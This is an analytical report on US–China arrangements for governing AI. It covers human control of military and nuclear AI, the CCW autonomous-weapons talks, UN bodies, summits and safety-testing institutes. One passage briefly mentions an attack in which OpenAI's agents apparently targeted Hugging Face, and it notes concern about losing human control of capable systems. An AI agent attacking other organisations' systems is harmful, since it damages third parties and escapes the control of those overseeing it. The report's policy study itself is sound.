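The Lima statement covers only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. A president deciding whether to launch depends on satellites and radar to detect an attack, software to interpret the signals and staff to present the options. AI could be used in every one of these steps without breaching the statement. The American nuclear posture review of 2022 went further and committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing the president's decision as well as executing it. "Informing" would cover the analysis of a warning, where a false alarm is most likely to start.

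Neither government is known to have wanted a machine to launch nuclear weapons, so neither gave up much by making the promise. It put China on record, which American officials had sought for months, but it does not bind Russia.

### Shenzhen: three American sentences and a Chinese one

The Shenzhen understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, but Bessent's statements differ on whether it covers all military decisions or only major operations. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne. He added that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

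The first version covers every military decision, while the other two cover only major ones. Its wording also implies that the machine makes the decision, with a human involved in some way. The version about autonomy is stricter on this point because it limits what the machine may do alone.

The Chinese wording is different again. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which cites Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This covers civilian as well as military AI, and it is a proposal, whereas Bessent described something the two countries had already agreed.

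The agreement appears in no written statement, so there is no text to settle the difference. That same week, the American delegation at the weapons talks in Geneva told other states that Trump and Xi had discussed human control of autonomous weapons, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by The Guardian. This makes it more likely that the subject came up in Shenzhen, but the claim again comes from the American side, and discussing human control doesn't mean agreeing on it.

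### Ninety seconds to decide

Suppose an American destroyer is sailing within range of a Chinese coastal missile battery during a crisis. An AI system on board combines radar data with intercepted signals, predicts that the battery is about to fire, and recommends destroying it. If the system is right, the crew has ninety seconds to act. The form human involvement takes depends on how the navy has set up the system.

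**A human approves.** The ship fires only if an officer says yes. If she has doubts or nobody is at the console, the ship doesn't fire and may be hit. In ninety seconds, she can read the recommendation and perhaps check one other sensor, but she can't repeat the analysis. An officer who has seen the system get it right a hundred times will probably agree with it, a tendency known as automation bias.

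**A human can veto.** The ship fires when the ninety seconds run out unless the officer stops it. She has the same screen and information, but if she hesitates, the ship now attacks the Chinese mainland instead of holding fire. A false alarm would lead to an attack if she were distracted.

**A human set the rules beforehand.** A week earlier, the commander authorized the system to strike any battery in a defined area that switched on its targeting radar. Nobody reviews this particular strike. The arrangement has a partial precedent, because warships have long carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles. But those guns shoot at objects that are already attacking, not at another country's territory.

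All three arrangements satisfy Bessent's sentence about not launching a major operation "without a human being involved", but his sentence about autonomy may exclude two of them. The Pentagon's 2023 directive classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human action, even if an operator can override it. By that definition, the ship's system is autonomous under both the veto and the advance rules, so Bessent's sentence would allow only approval. But he limited that sentence to major actions, and a strike on a single battery may not be one. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be involved* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Xinhua's "under human control" fits approval and veto, and a lawyer could argue that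 it also covers the advance rules if somebody can switch the system off.

Ninety seconds is not an extreme assumption. Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds or less. Planners had presumably chosen many of those targets in advance, and teams work in parallel, so the figure does not measure how long anyone thought about each strike. But it shows how many decisions a modern campaign requires, and why a commander might prefer vetoing strikes to approving each one.

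Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI for the same reason, to decide faster than an opponent. He expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on its recommendations unless clear limits reserve some decisions for people. He also complains that too few concrete scenarios show how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Governments could work through cases like the destroyer's in an afternoon, and would learn more about each other's position than they have from the Shenzhen statements.

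### Declarations and votes

More than a hundred other states have taken positions on military AI. The table lists the main texts and how the three largest military powers responded to them.

| Date | Text | Support | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | REAIM call to action, The Hague | About 60 states | Yes | Yes | No |
| November 2023 | Political Declaration | Nearly 60 states by late 2024 | Yes, as author | No | No |
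| December 2023 | General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | 152 for, 4 against, 11 abstaining | For | Abstained | Against |
| September 2024 | REAIM blueprint, Seoul | 61 states | Yes | No | No |
| December 2024 | General Assembly resolution on military AI | 159 for, 2 against, 5 abstaining | For | For | Against |
| February 2026 | REAIM principles, A Coruña | 35 of 85 states attending | No | No | No |
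| October 2026 | First Committee resolution on autonomous weapons | 163 for, 5 against, 9 abstaining | Against | Abstained | Against |

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to have senior officials review the most consequential uses, to test systems for their intended purpose, to train operators against automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways. These promises are not legally binding. The first draft, of February 2023, had a clause on human control of nuclear weapons, but the version that states began endorsing that November omits it.

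The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) summits. China endorsed the short call to action in The Hague but declined the longer blueprint in Seoul. Two months later, it agreed with the United States on the single sentence in Lima. China may prefer a brief text negotiated directly with the United States to a long one drafted by American allies. By the third summit, in Spain, the United States had also stopped endorsing the summit documents, and the number of supporting states fell by more than a third.

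The American change is even clearer at the United Nations. The United States voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons under Biden, but voted against the successor resolutions in 2025 and 2026 under Trump. On 29 October 2026 only Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus joined it in opposition, while China abstained along with states such as Iran and Saudi Arabia, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. That vote took place in the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. Such resolutions ask states to act but are not legally binding.

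The December 2024 resolution on military AI is the only one of these UN texts that Washington and Beijing both supported. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views, and neither power had reason to fear either step. A year later the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command with 118 votes in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Washington had already promised human control over nuclear use in its own policy and in the statement with Xi, so it probably objected less to the principle than to letting a UN majority, mostly states without nuclear weapons, elaborate on it.

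China has meanwhile looked for partners in Europe. In November 2026 the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers, Wang Yi and Tom Berendsen, issued a joint statement in Beijing supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI, with a role for the United Nations, according to El Balad, an Egyptian outlet that relays the South China Morning Post. The Netherlands is a well-chosen partner because it held the first REAIM summit, chaired the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons, and is home to ASML, which makes chip-making equipment that China wants to buy. The two countries also promised to continue their dialogue on export controls, and Berendsen criticized an American bill that would tighten them. The Netherlands is a NATO member, but the statement does not commit the United States to anything, and China and the United States produced no joint text on military AI that month. As reported,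 the statement contains no specific rule for China either.

### The autonomous-weapons talks

The most detailed work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties, including all three powers. It restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and its parties add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. A 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before armies had used them, the closest precedent for acting early on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor data instead of human input.

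Government experts have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade, and adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 the convention's parties told them to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", a phrase that let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same document. By September 2026 more than 70 states considered the resulting text a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

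#### The text of September 2026

日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese account based on the UN documents, summarizes the report that the experts adopted on 4 September. The text covers weapons that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. It excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the specific target and the timing. The text would therefore cover the destroyer if the commander had only set rules a week earlier, but not if an officer had to approve the strike.

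A weapon that falls within the definition is not automatically illegal. States should operate it under a responsible human chain of command and limit its types of target, how long it operates and where. They should also be able to stop it where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias. Responsibility for its use cannot pass to a machine. A commander could meet all of these conditions by setting careful rules beforehand.

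The American and Russian delegations spent about fifteen hours amending an earlier draft and removed a requirement that a human check military targets identified by AI before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine, a Ukrainian news outlet. Its account is brief but consistent with *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026), which cites two diplomatic sources who describe late American and Russian deletions. If the account is right, the delegations removed the clause that would have required human approval, and eleven weeks later Bessent announced something close to that requirement as a presidential achievement.

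The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) complained that the experts had confirmed only general principles of humanitarian law and had not agreed on what to prohibit. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. The ban on unpredictable weapons had broad support, 日本時事新聞 reports, but was left out of the final text.

#### The review conference

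The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with this text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology changed and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Britain, France and Germany wanted to negotiate an instrument while leaving open whether it would be legally binding, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

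Russia's opposition was largely procedural. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), it blocked the agenda on the first day, and the conference never adopted one. Excélsior reports that Russia also wanted to stop the European Union, an observer, from speaking so that it could not condemn the war in Ukraine. Diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians were acting in bad faith while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. The United States opposed a treaty but wanted the meeting to produce some document, and it had formally approached at least six governments for support before the September session ended.

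The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Early on Saturday 21 November they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold reports that Russia had refused the word "negotiate". The experts will meet for ten days a year, as the United States had proposed. They will report in 2028, the date in a proposal by the conference's Swiss president for a binding protocol, and will recommend whether the instrument should be binding.

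Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". Nakamitsu has a point, since the experts may now write the instrument itself, not just its elements. But the same consensus rule will apply in 2028, and nothing suggests that Russia will have changed its position by then.

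States that want a treaty sooner could write one elsewhere, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. Willing governments can move quickly that way because no state has a veto. But the United States, Russia and China all stayed out of the cluster munitions treaty, and they would probably stay out of this one. Japan's government argued in 2024 that rules would work only if states with advanced technology took part. For Japan, a treaty without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict its own forces but not theirs.

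### What each power gains from vague terms

China can support a ban because it defines the banned weapon so narrowly. In papers for the CCW experts in 2018 and 2022 it listed five characteristics of an unacceptable autonomous weapon:

- it is lethal;
- no human intervenes or exercises control at any stage of its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it attacks indiscriminately;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what humans expect.

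On the usual reading, a weapon must meet all five criteria to fall under the definition, and hardly any army would want a weapon that did. A drone swarm that picks its own targets but can be recalled would be acceptable, as would all three versions of the destroyer's system, provided the crew could turn it off. The definition therefore allows Beijing to side with the many states that want a treaty without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

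It also explains how China could abstain on 29 October and then, three weeks later, join the states in Geneva that were open to a new protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls this calculated ambiguity. She told Excélsior that China says it favours a binding instrument when conditions are ripe. American and Russian opposition keeps those conditions from being met, so China has not had to show what it would sign.

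The United States gets its flexibility from a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which Pentagon policy has called for since 2012. "Appropriate" can mean human approval for one weapon and rules set in advance for another. There are good military reasons for this, since a person can't approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles, and a rule that fits today's drones may fit the next generation badly. But the phrase also leaves the Pentagon to judge its own systems. The presidents' Shenzhen talks on human control also help the United States politically, because its delegation in Geneva could cite them while declining to put human control in a treaty.

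Russia gains mainly from delay. It is fighting a war in which both sides are making their drones more autonomous, and until there are rules it can develop such weapons freely. It also has less need than China to look cooperative, because it has already voted against the resolutions of 2023, 2024 and 2026.

This freedom creates risks for all three. A Chinese battery commander who knew that American ships never fired without an officer's approval could risk switching on his radar as a warning. If the ship may fire by default, doing so could get him killed, and he might decide to shoot first. The vaguer the rules, the more each side has to assume the worst about the other's machines. Armed forces accept this partly because the alternative would be to tell an opponent how they make decisions and how long it takes them.

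### The five tests applied to military AI

The Shenzhen understanding passes only the first two tests. The other arrangements score as follows.

| Arrangement | Both powers take part | Advanced AI | Shared text | Follow-up | Compliance can be checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lima statement, 2024 | Yes | Yes, for nuclear use | Nearly, matching accounts | No | No |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | No, China stayed out | Yes | Yes | Meetings of endorsing states | No |
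| REAIM, 2026 | No, neither endorsed | Yes | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| UN resolution on military AI, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Report and consultations | No |
| CCW talks, 2026 mandate | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 1 March 2027 | No |
| China–Netherlands statement, 2026 | No, China only | Yes | Yes | Dialogue promised | No |

The CCW, which campaigners criticize more than any other forum, passes four tests, as does the much thinner 2024 resolution. Lima and Shenzhen, the two agreements that presidents made, do worse. The CCW has a common definition, an adopted text, dates for its next meetings and the participation of all three military powers. They stay because each can veto the result, and so the text doesn't require any of them to give up a weapon.

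## Which international bodies work on AI risk, and do both powers take part?

About a dozen international bodies deal with the risks of civilian AI, and the United States and China work together in fewer than half of them. The bodies with the most members belong to the United Nations. China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, a position its foreign ministry repeated in September 2026 (Global Times, *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*). The United States helped start the UN's work on AI but now opposes most of it.

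### One General Assembly resolution from each power

The General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The United States drafted it, and more than 120 states, including China, co-sponsored it. It encourages governments to promote safe and trustworthy AI, to have developers look for risks before releasing a system, and to protect human rights when they use the technology.

China followed with its own resolution on 1 July 2024, co-sponsored by more than 140 states, including the United States. It focuses on capacity-building, the UN's term for helping poorer countries acquire the skills, data and computing power to use AI. It also calls for a non-discriminatory business environment, which China believes American chip restrictions deny to its companies.

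Each government gave up little by supporting the other's resolution, because both resolutions leave out military AI, are non-binding, and created no body to carry them out. They still show what each power wanted from the UN at the time, since the American text was mainly about making AI safe and the Chinese text about making it available.

### The scientific panel

In September 2024 UN members promised to create two permanent bodies for AI. After eleven months of negotiation, the General Assembly adopted the terms for both by consensus in August 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who publish a yearly assessment of the technology's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting open to all governments.

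The Trump administration did not block this resolution, though it was willing to object to others. At the same session, it demanded a recorded vote on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it.

Six months later the United States did object. The Secretary-General had proposed 40 panel members, and the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026, the date given in UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). Paraguay cast the other opposing vote, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine supported the panel but suspected the Russian nominee of a conflict of interest because of his links to a state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not vote.

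The American representative called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She invoked national sovereignty and argued that the UN should focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

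The panel only summarizes and analyzes existing research, so it can't regulate anything. A better argument for the American position is that scientific reports can lead to rules. The UN's climate panel published its first assessment in 1990, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. An administration that wants no global rules for AI has some reason to oppose the panel early, but by opposing it, the administration also gives up influence over the evidence other governments will use.

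The panel's members do not represent their governments. They were chosen through an independent review of more than 2,600 candidates, according to IT-Online, a South African news site. Two are American and two are Chinese. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, lead the panel. Britain asked the members to agree on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

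The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from AI science and security to agriculture, culture and child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio said at its release that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. But severe risks are only one of the report's many subjects, and 40 people had only about three months to cover them all.

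The panel can also work on narrower subjects. In September, as the General Assembly opened, the panel published a brief on AI agents that covered the Hugging Face attack about two months earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government without its own experts could learn from the brief what had happened without relying on OpenAI or Washington.

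### The Global Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, and companies, academics and campaign groups took part alongside governments. Xinhua reports that the second is due in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue is a forum for discussion and has no power to adopt rules.

The preparations may have been more informative than the meeting. Starting in January, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions and compared different groups' priorities. IT-Online reports that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first.

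Submissions were voluntary, so the result is not a representative poll of world opinion, but it helps explain why near-universal membership has not produced a strong focus on dangerous AI. Most governments have no frontier AI company to regulate. They can do little about how a laboratory in San Francisco or Hangzhou tests its models, but they can ask for data centres and training. Their votes at the UN therefore favour China's agenda, which offers both, over one focused on safety rules.

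Safety and capacity-building can overlap. Song Haitao, a panel member who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Dialogue that developing countries lacked the ability to evaluate AI systems and audit their security. Teaching them to do this would serve both purposes. But a government that wants help with evaluation doesn't necessarily want limits on what anyone may build.

Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A senior official of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for communications technology, thought binding global frameworks could not be achieved in the current political climate.

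### Technical standards

The ITU writes technical standards, which companies and governments follow voluntarily. In March 2025 it adopted one for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI products. A Chinese state-backed academy is leading work to turn the standard into a working test system. Stokel-Walker also describes a new ITU group on verifying the identity of AI agents, supported by Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments.

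Both powers are ITU members, and its secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, is American. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity standards, complained that Western executives no longer know what the organization is, while the Chinese have planned their participation. The United States is more active in a joint committee on AI run by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The American standards institute runs the committee's secretariat, and China also takes part.

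International standards matter because trade rules encourage governments to base their regulations on them. If China wrote the accepted test for a safe model, that test could end up in the laws of dozens of countries. But a benchmark doesn't oblige a laboratory to submit a model, or to hold back one that does badly.

The ITU also launched an AI for Good Global Commission in July, with more than 40 members, including heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese company ZTE. Neither the American nor the Chinese government belongs to it. The commission is supposed to widen access to AI and build trust in the technology. It has no authority to make rules.

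### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose AI rules on every country, because member states must carry out its decisions. In 1991 it sent weapons inspectors to Iraq, and in 2004 it required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. The United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its resolutions.

On 23 September 2026 France convened a ministerial meeting of the UN Security Council on AI and international security. The Council had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, and a UN transcript records a third debate in September 2025. The Center on International Cooperation, a research group at New York University, calls the 2026 meeting the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including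 the risk of losing human control.

Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke. Global Times cited a Reuters report that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot would also brief the Council, but Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) names no Chinese company among the speakers. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the meeting that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because American models were more restricted, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

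All four speakers wanted better reporting of AI incidents. Bengio asked for a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report it. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted governments to have secure channels for warning one another about new vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a notification system for incidents that affect global security, and Delangue suggested requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents did. Two days later the United States and China announced an incident channel between themselves, close to what the speakers wanted for all countries.

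The United States was not willing to do so through the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He wanted international bodies to share good practices so that each country could build its own expertise. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had used nearly the same words in July to explain why the world needed the scientific panel.

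China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported cross-border cooperation and emergency response, but also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony". He asked technology giants to accept legal regulation and public oversight. Xinhua reports that Russia wanted each state to decide for itself how humans should control AI, and favoured consensus-based talks between governments. This put its position on national control closer to Washington's than to Beijing's.

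The Council's September meeting was only a briefing, so there was nothing to vote on. France wanted a global governance mechanism. Britain wanted AI companies to be more transparent, and it plans to put AI at the centre of its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). The United States and China both belong to the G20 and endorsed its short AI principles in 2019.

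### The summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments also discuss AI at a series of summits outside the UN. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together and to meet again.

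On the second day, however, a smaller group of governments and companies discussed testing models before release. The resulting statement had American and European support, but China was not part of it.

The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced more detailed commitments. Twenty-seven countries and the EU promised to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe, for example if it helped someone build a biological weapon. The Chinese government attended but did not sign. Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, separately promised to publish safety policies and not to release a model whose risks they could not keep below thresholds they set themselves.

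France changed the emphasis at the Paris summit in February 2025. About sixty countries, including China, supported a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which contained no thresholds for severe risk. The United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The British government instead objected that the text dealt too little with national security and gave too little practical detail on global governance.

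India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Eighty-eight countries and organizations, including the United States and China, supported its declaration, which favours wide access to AI and several voluntary projects. Kratsios said there that same week that the United States rejected global governance of AI, and he evidently saw no conflict with the declaration.

Both powers signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, but only the Bletchley text deals mainly with the dangers of frontier models. China did not sign when the text became more specific about those dangers, nor did the United States when the focus moved towards inclusion and sustainability. The New Delhi text had three times as many signatories as the Bletchley one, and its commitments were easier to make.

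### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work. Bengio chairs it, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second.

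The report has an advisory panel of nominees from about 30 countries and from the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The writing team makes the final decisions on content. The Chinese government supported both full editions. The American government supported the first but not the second, although it had commented on drafts.

The Safety Report and the UN panel overlap, with Bengio leading both. The Safety Report is narrower and covers severe risks in more depth, while the panel has a General Assembly mandate and draws its experts from every region. The United States has now distanced itself from both. Neither report requires governments to act on its findings, so the United States withdrew more to avoid endorsing a common assessment than to avoid an obligation.

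### The network of national institutes

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute around the time of Bletchley. These are government bodies that test models and develop testing methods. Several other countries followed, and in November 2024 the institutes met in San Francisco as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

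The word "safety" has since disappeared from most of the names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and that June the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which Britain now coordinates.

The network's new name may signal a change of policy, but it may also have helped keep the United States in the network. An administration that distrusts the language of AI safety can accept measurement as a technical activity that helps American companies sell their products. Members have jointly tested AI agents and how models behave in different languages. They also share methods, but the network can't order a company to do anything.

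China is not a member of the Western network of institutes. In February 2025, Chinese research institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris as a counterpart to the foreign institutes. The association is a network of existing organizations rather than a single government laboratory, and it lets Chinese experts meet foreigners under a common name.

The institutes also compete. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models and presented it as evidence that they were less secure and less capable than American ones. It could test them without China's consent because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. A joint evaluation would have let Chinese specialists dispute the method before publication, and each side would at least have learned how the other measures danger.

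### Clubs with one of the powers

**The G7**, which includes the United States and six allies, agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023. It asks them to test models, report serious incidents and protect weights from theft. Companies follow it voluntarily and describe their own practices in reports that the OECD collects. China is not a member, but its companies can also choose to follow the code.

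**The OECD** adopted the first intergovernmental principles on AI in 2019, and 47 governments, including the United States, now adhere to them. China does not, but it endorsed G20 principles that year that draw on the OECD's. The OECD has also published a definition of an AI incident and a common format for reporting one. American and Chinese officials could borrow from both when they decide what should trigger a call on their own channel, though China would probably want changes because it had no part in writing them.

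**The Council of Europe**, a human rights organization separate from the EU, produced the only treaty on this list with substantive rules. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report on how they do so. The Biden administration signed it, but the United States has not ratified it, and China took no part in the negotiations. The convention lets states exempt activities that protect national security and largely excludes research on systems not yet in use, so it would do little about a dangerous model inside a laboratory even if both powers joined.

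**BRICS**, whose members include China, Russia, India and Brazil, issued a non-binding statement on AI governance in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The leaders wanted a central role for the UN and fair access for developing countries. India also works closely with the United States on technology, so the group doesn't represent a single Chinese-led camp.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a permanent organization of its own in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with headquarters in the city. Guterres attended the ceremony, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan and Indonesia. Arab48, an Arabic news site, also lists Brazil, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and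 ten African states.

No member of the G7 or the EU signed, according to *Waico*, an opinion piece in The Business Times. The article argues that Western governments are wrong to see the organization as a show, because it could influence the way much of the world uses AI even without formal authority. For instance, a country that builds its hospitals' software around Chinese models may later prefer Chinese standards for testing them.

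China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, and La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China was the first country to do so. By then the number of founding members had grown to 38. Russia accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree, so it may have confused the two.

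The organization plans mainly to spread the use of AI. According to Klerk.ru, members are to exchange experience, coordinate national strategies, run joint research and education projects, and introduce AI in industry and medicine. The founding agreement also lists safety among the organization's aims, but no specific duty for frontier AI developers has emerged.

WAICO has held its first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*. Iran, which joined in August, proposed a department for AI ethics. An Iranian diplomat at the summit accused the United States and Israel of killing 168 students at a school with the help of AI, and criticized technological restrictions and sanctions.

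Speeches like that will not make the United States more likely to join Waico, although China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited it to do so shortly before the Shenzhen summit in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*. China also invited the EU, Zerkalo.az reports, but the EU has already joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and other materials for AI. A government can belong to both, since Pax Silica is about supply chains and Waico is about cooperation and access, but the two increasingly look like rival camps.

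### The bodies side by side

The table shows each body's position in early December 2026. Few of them publish a budget for their AI work, so the resources column has little in it.

| Body | Members | Task | Known resources | United States | China | Binding | Power to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts from every region | Yearly assessment | 40 experts | Voted against; two Americans serve | In favour; two Chinese serve | No | No |
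| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Discussion | – | Entitled to attend, objects | In | No | No |
| Security Council | 15 states | Peace and security | – | In, with veto | In, with veto | Possible, nothing on AI yet | Possible, unused for AI |
| ITU | 194 states | Technical standards | – | In | In | No | No |
| G20 | 19 states, EU and African Union | Principles of 2019 | – | In | In | No | No |
| AI summits | 88 signatories in 2026 | Declarations | – | Signed all but Paris | Signed all but Seoul | No | No |
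| International AI Safety Report | About 30 countries, UN, EU, OECD | Review of evidence | Over 100 experts | Out since 2026 | In | No | No |
| Institute network | Nine states and EU | Testing methods | British institute: about £66 million a year | In | Out | No | Tests, usually by consent |
| G7 code | Seven states and EU | Conduct of developers | – | In | Out | No | Companies report on themselves |
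| OECD principles | 47 adherents | Principles, incident reporting | – | In | Out | No | No |
| Council of Europe convention | Signatories in and beyond Europe | Human rights and AI | – | Signed, not ratified | Out | Yes, for parties once in force | Reports by parties |
| BRICS | Emerging economies | Political statements | – | Out | In | No | No |
| WAICO | 38 signatories | Cooperation and access | Seat in Shanghai | Out, invited | In, host | Founding treaty, no known rules for developers | None known |

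Bodies that do more specific work on advanced AI are less likely to include both powers. The G7 code has concrete advice for frontier developers, and the institute network has technical staff who can test those developers' models, but China is in neither. Where both governments take part, as in New Delhi or the G20, the texts are general enough for each to interpret them as supporting its own policy. Bletchley is the main exception, but its signatories promised little more than to study the problem.

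The United States chose to withhold support from the UN panel and the second Safety Report, and it could return after a change of policy. China can't simply join the G7, and it would need the existing members' approval to join the institute network. A Western government that complains about China's absence from technical work could therefore do something about it, for instance by inviting Chinese testers to a joint exercise on a subject that reveals no military secrets.

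The Trump administration accepts technical exchange and general statements but opposes bodies that might acquire authority over American companies. China is more comfortable with UN bodies, partly because they have no authority over Chinese companies either. China has not had to show whether it would accept foreign inspectors in its laboratories.

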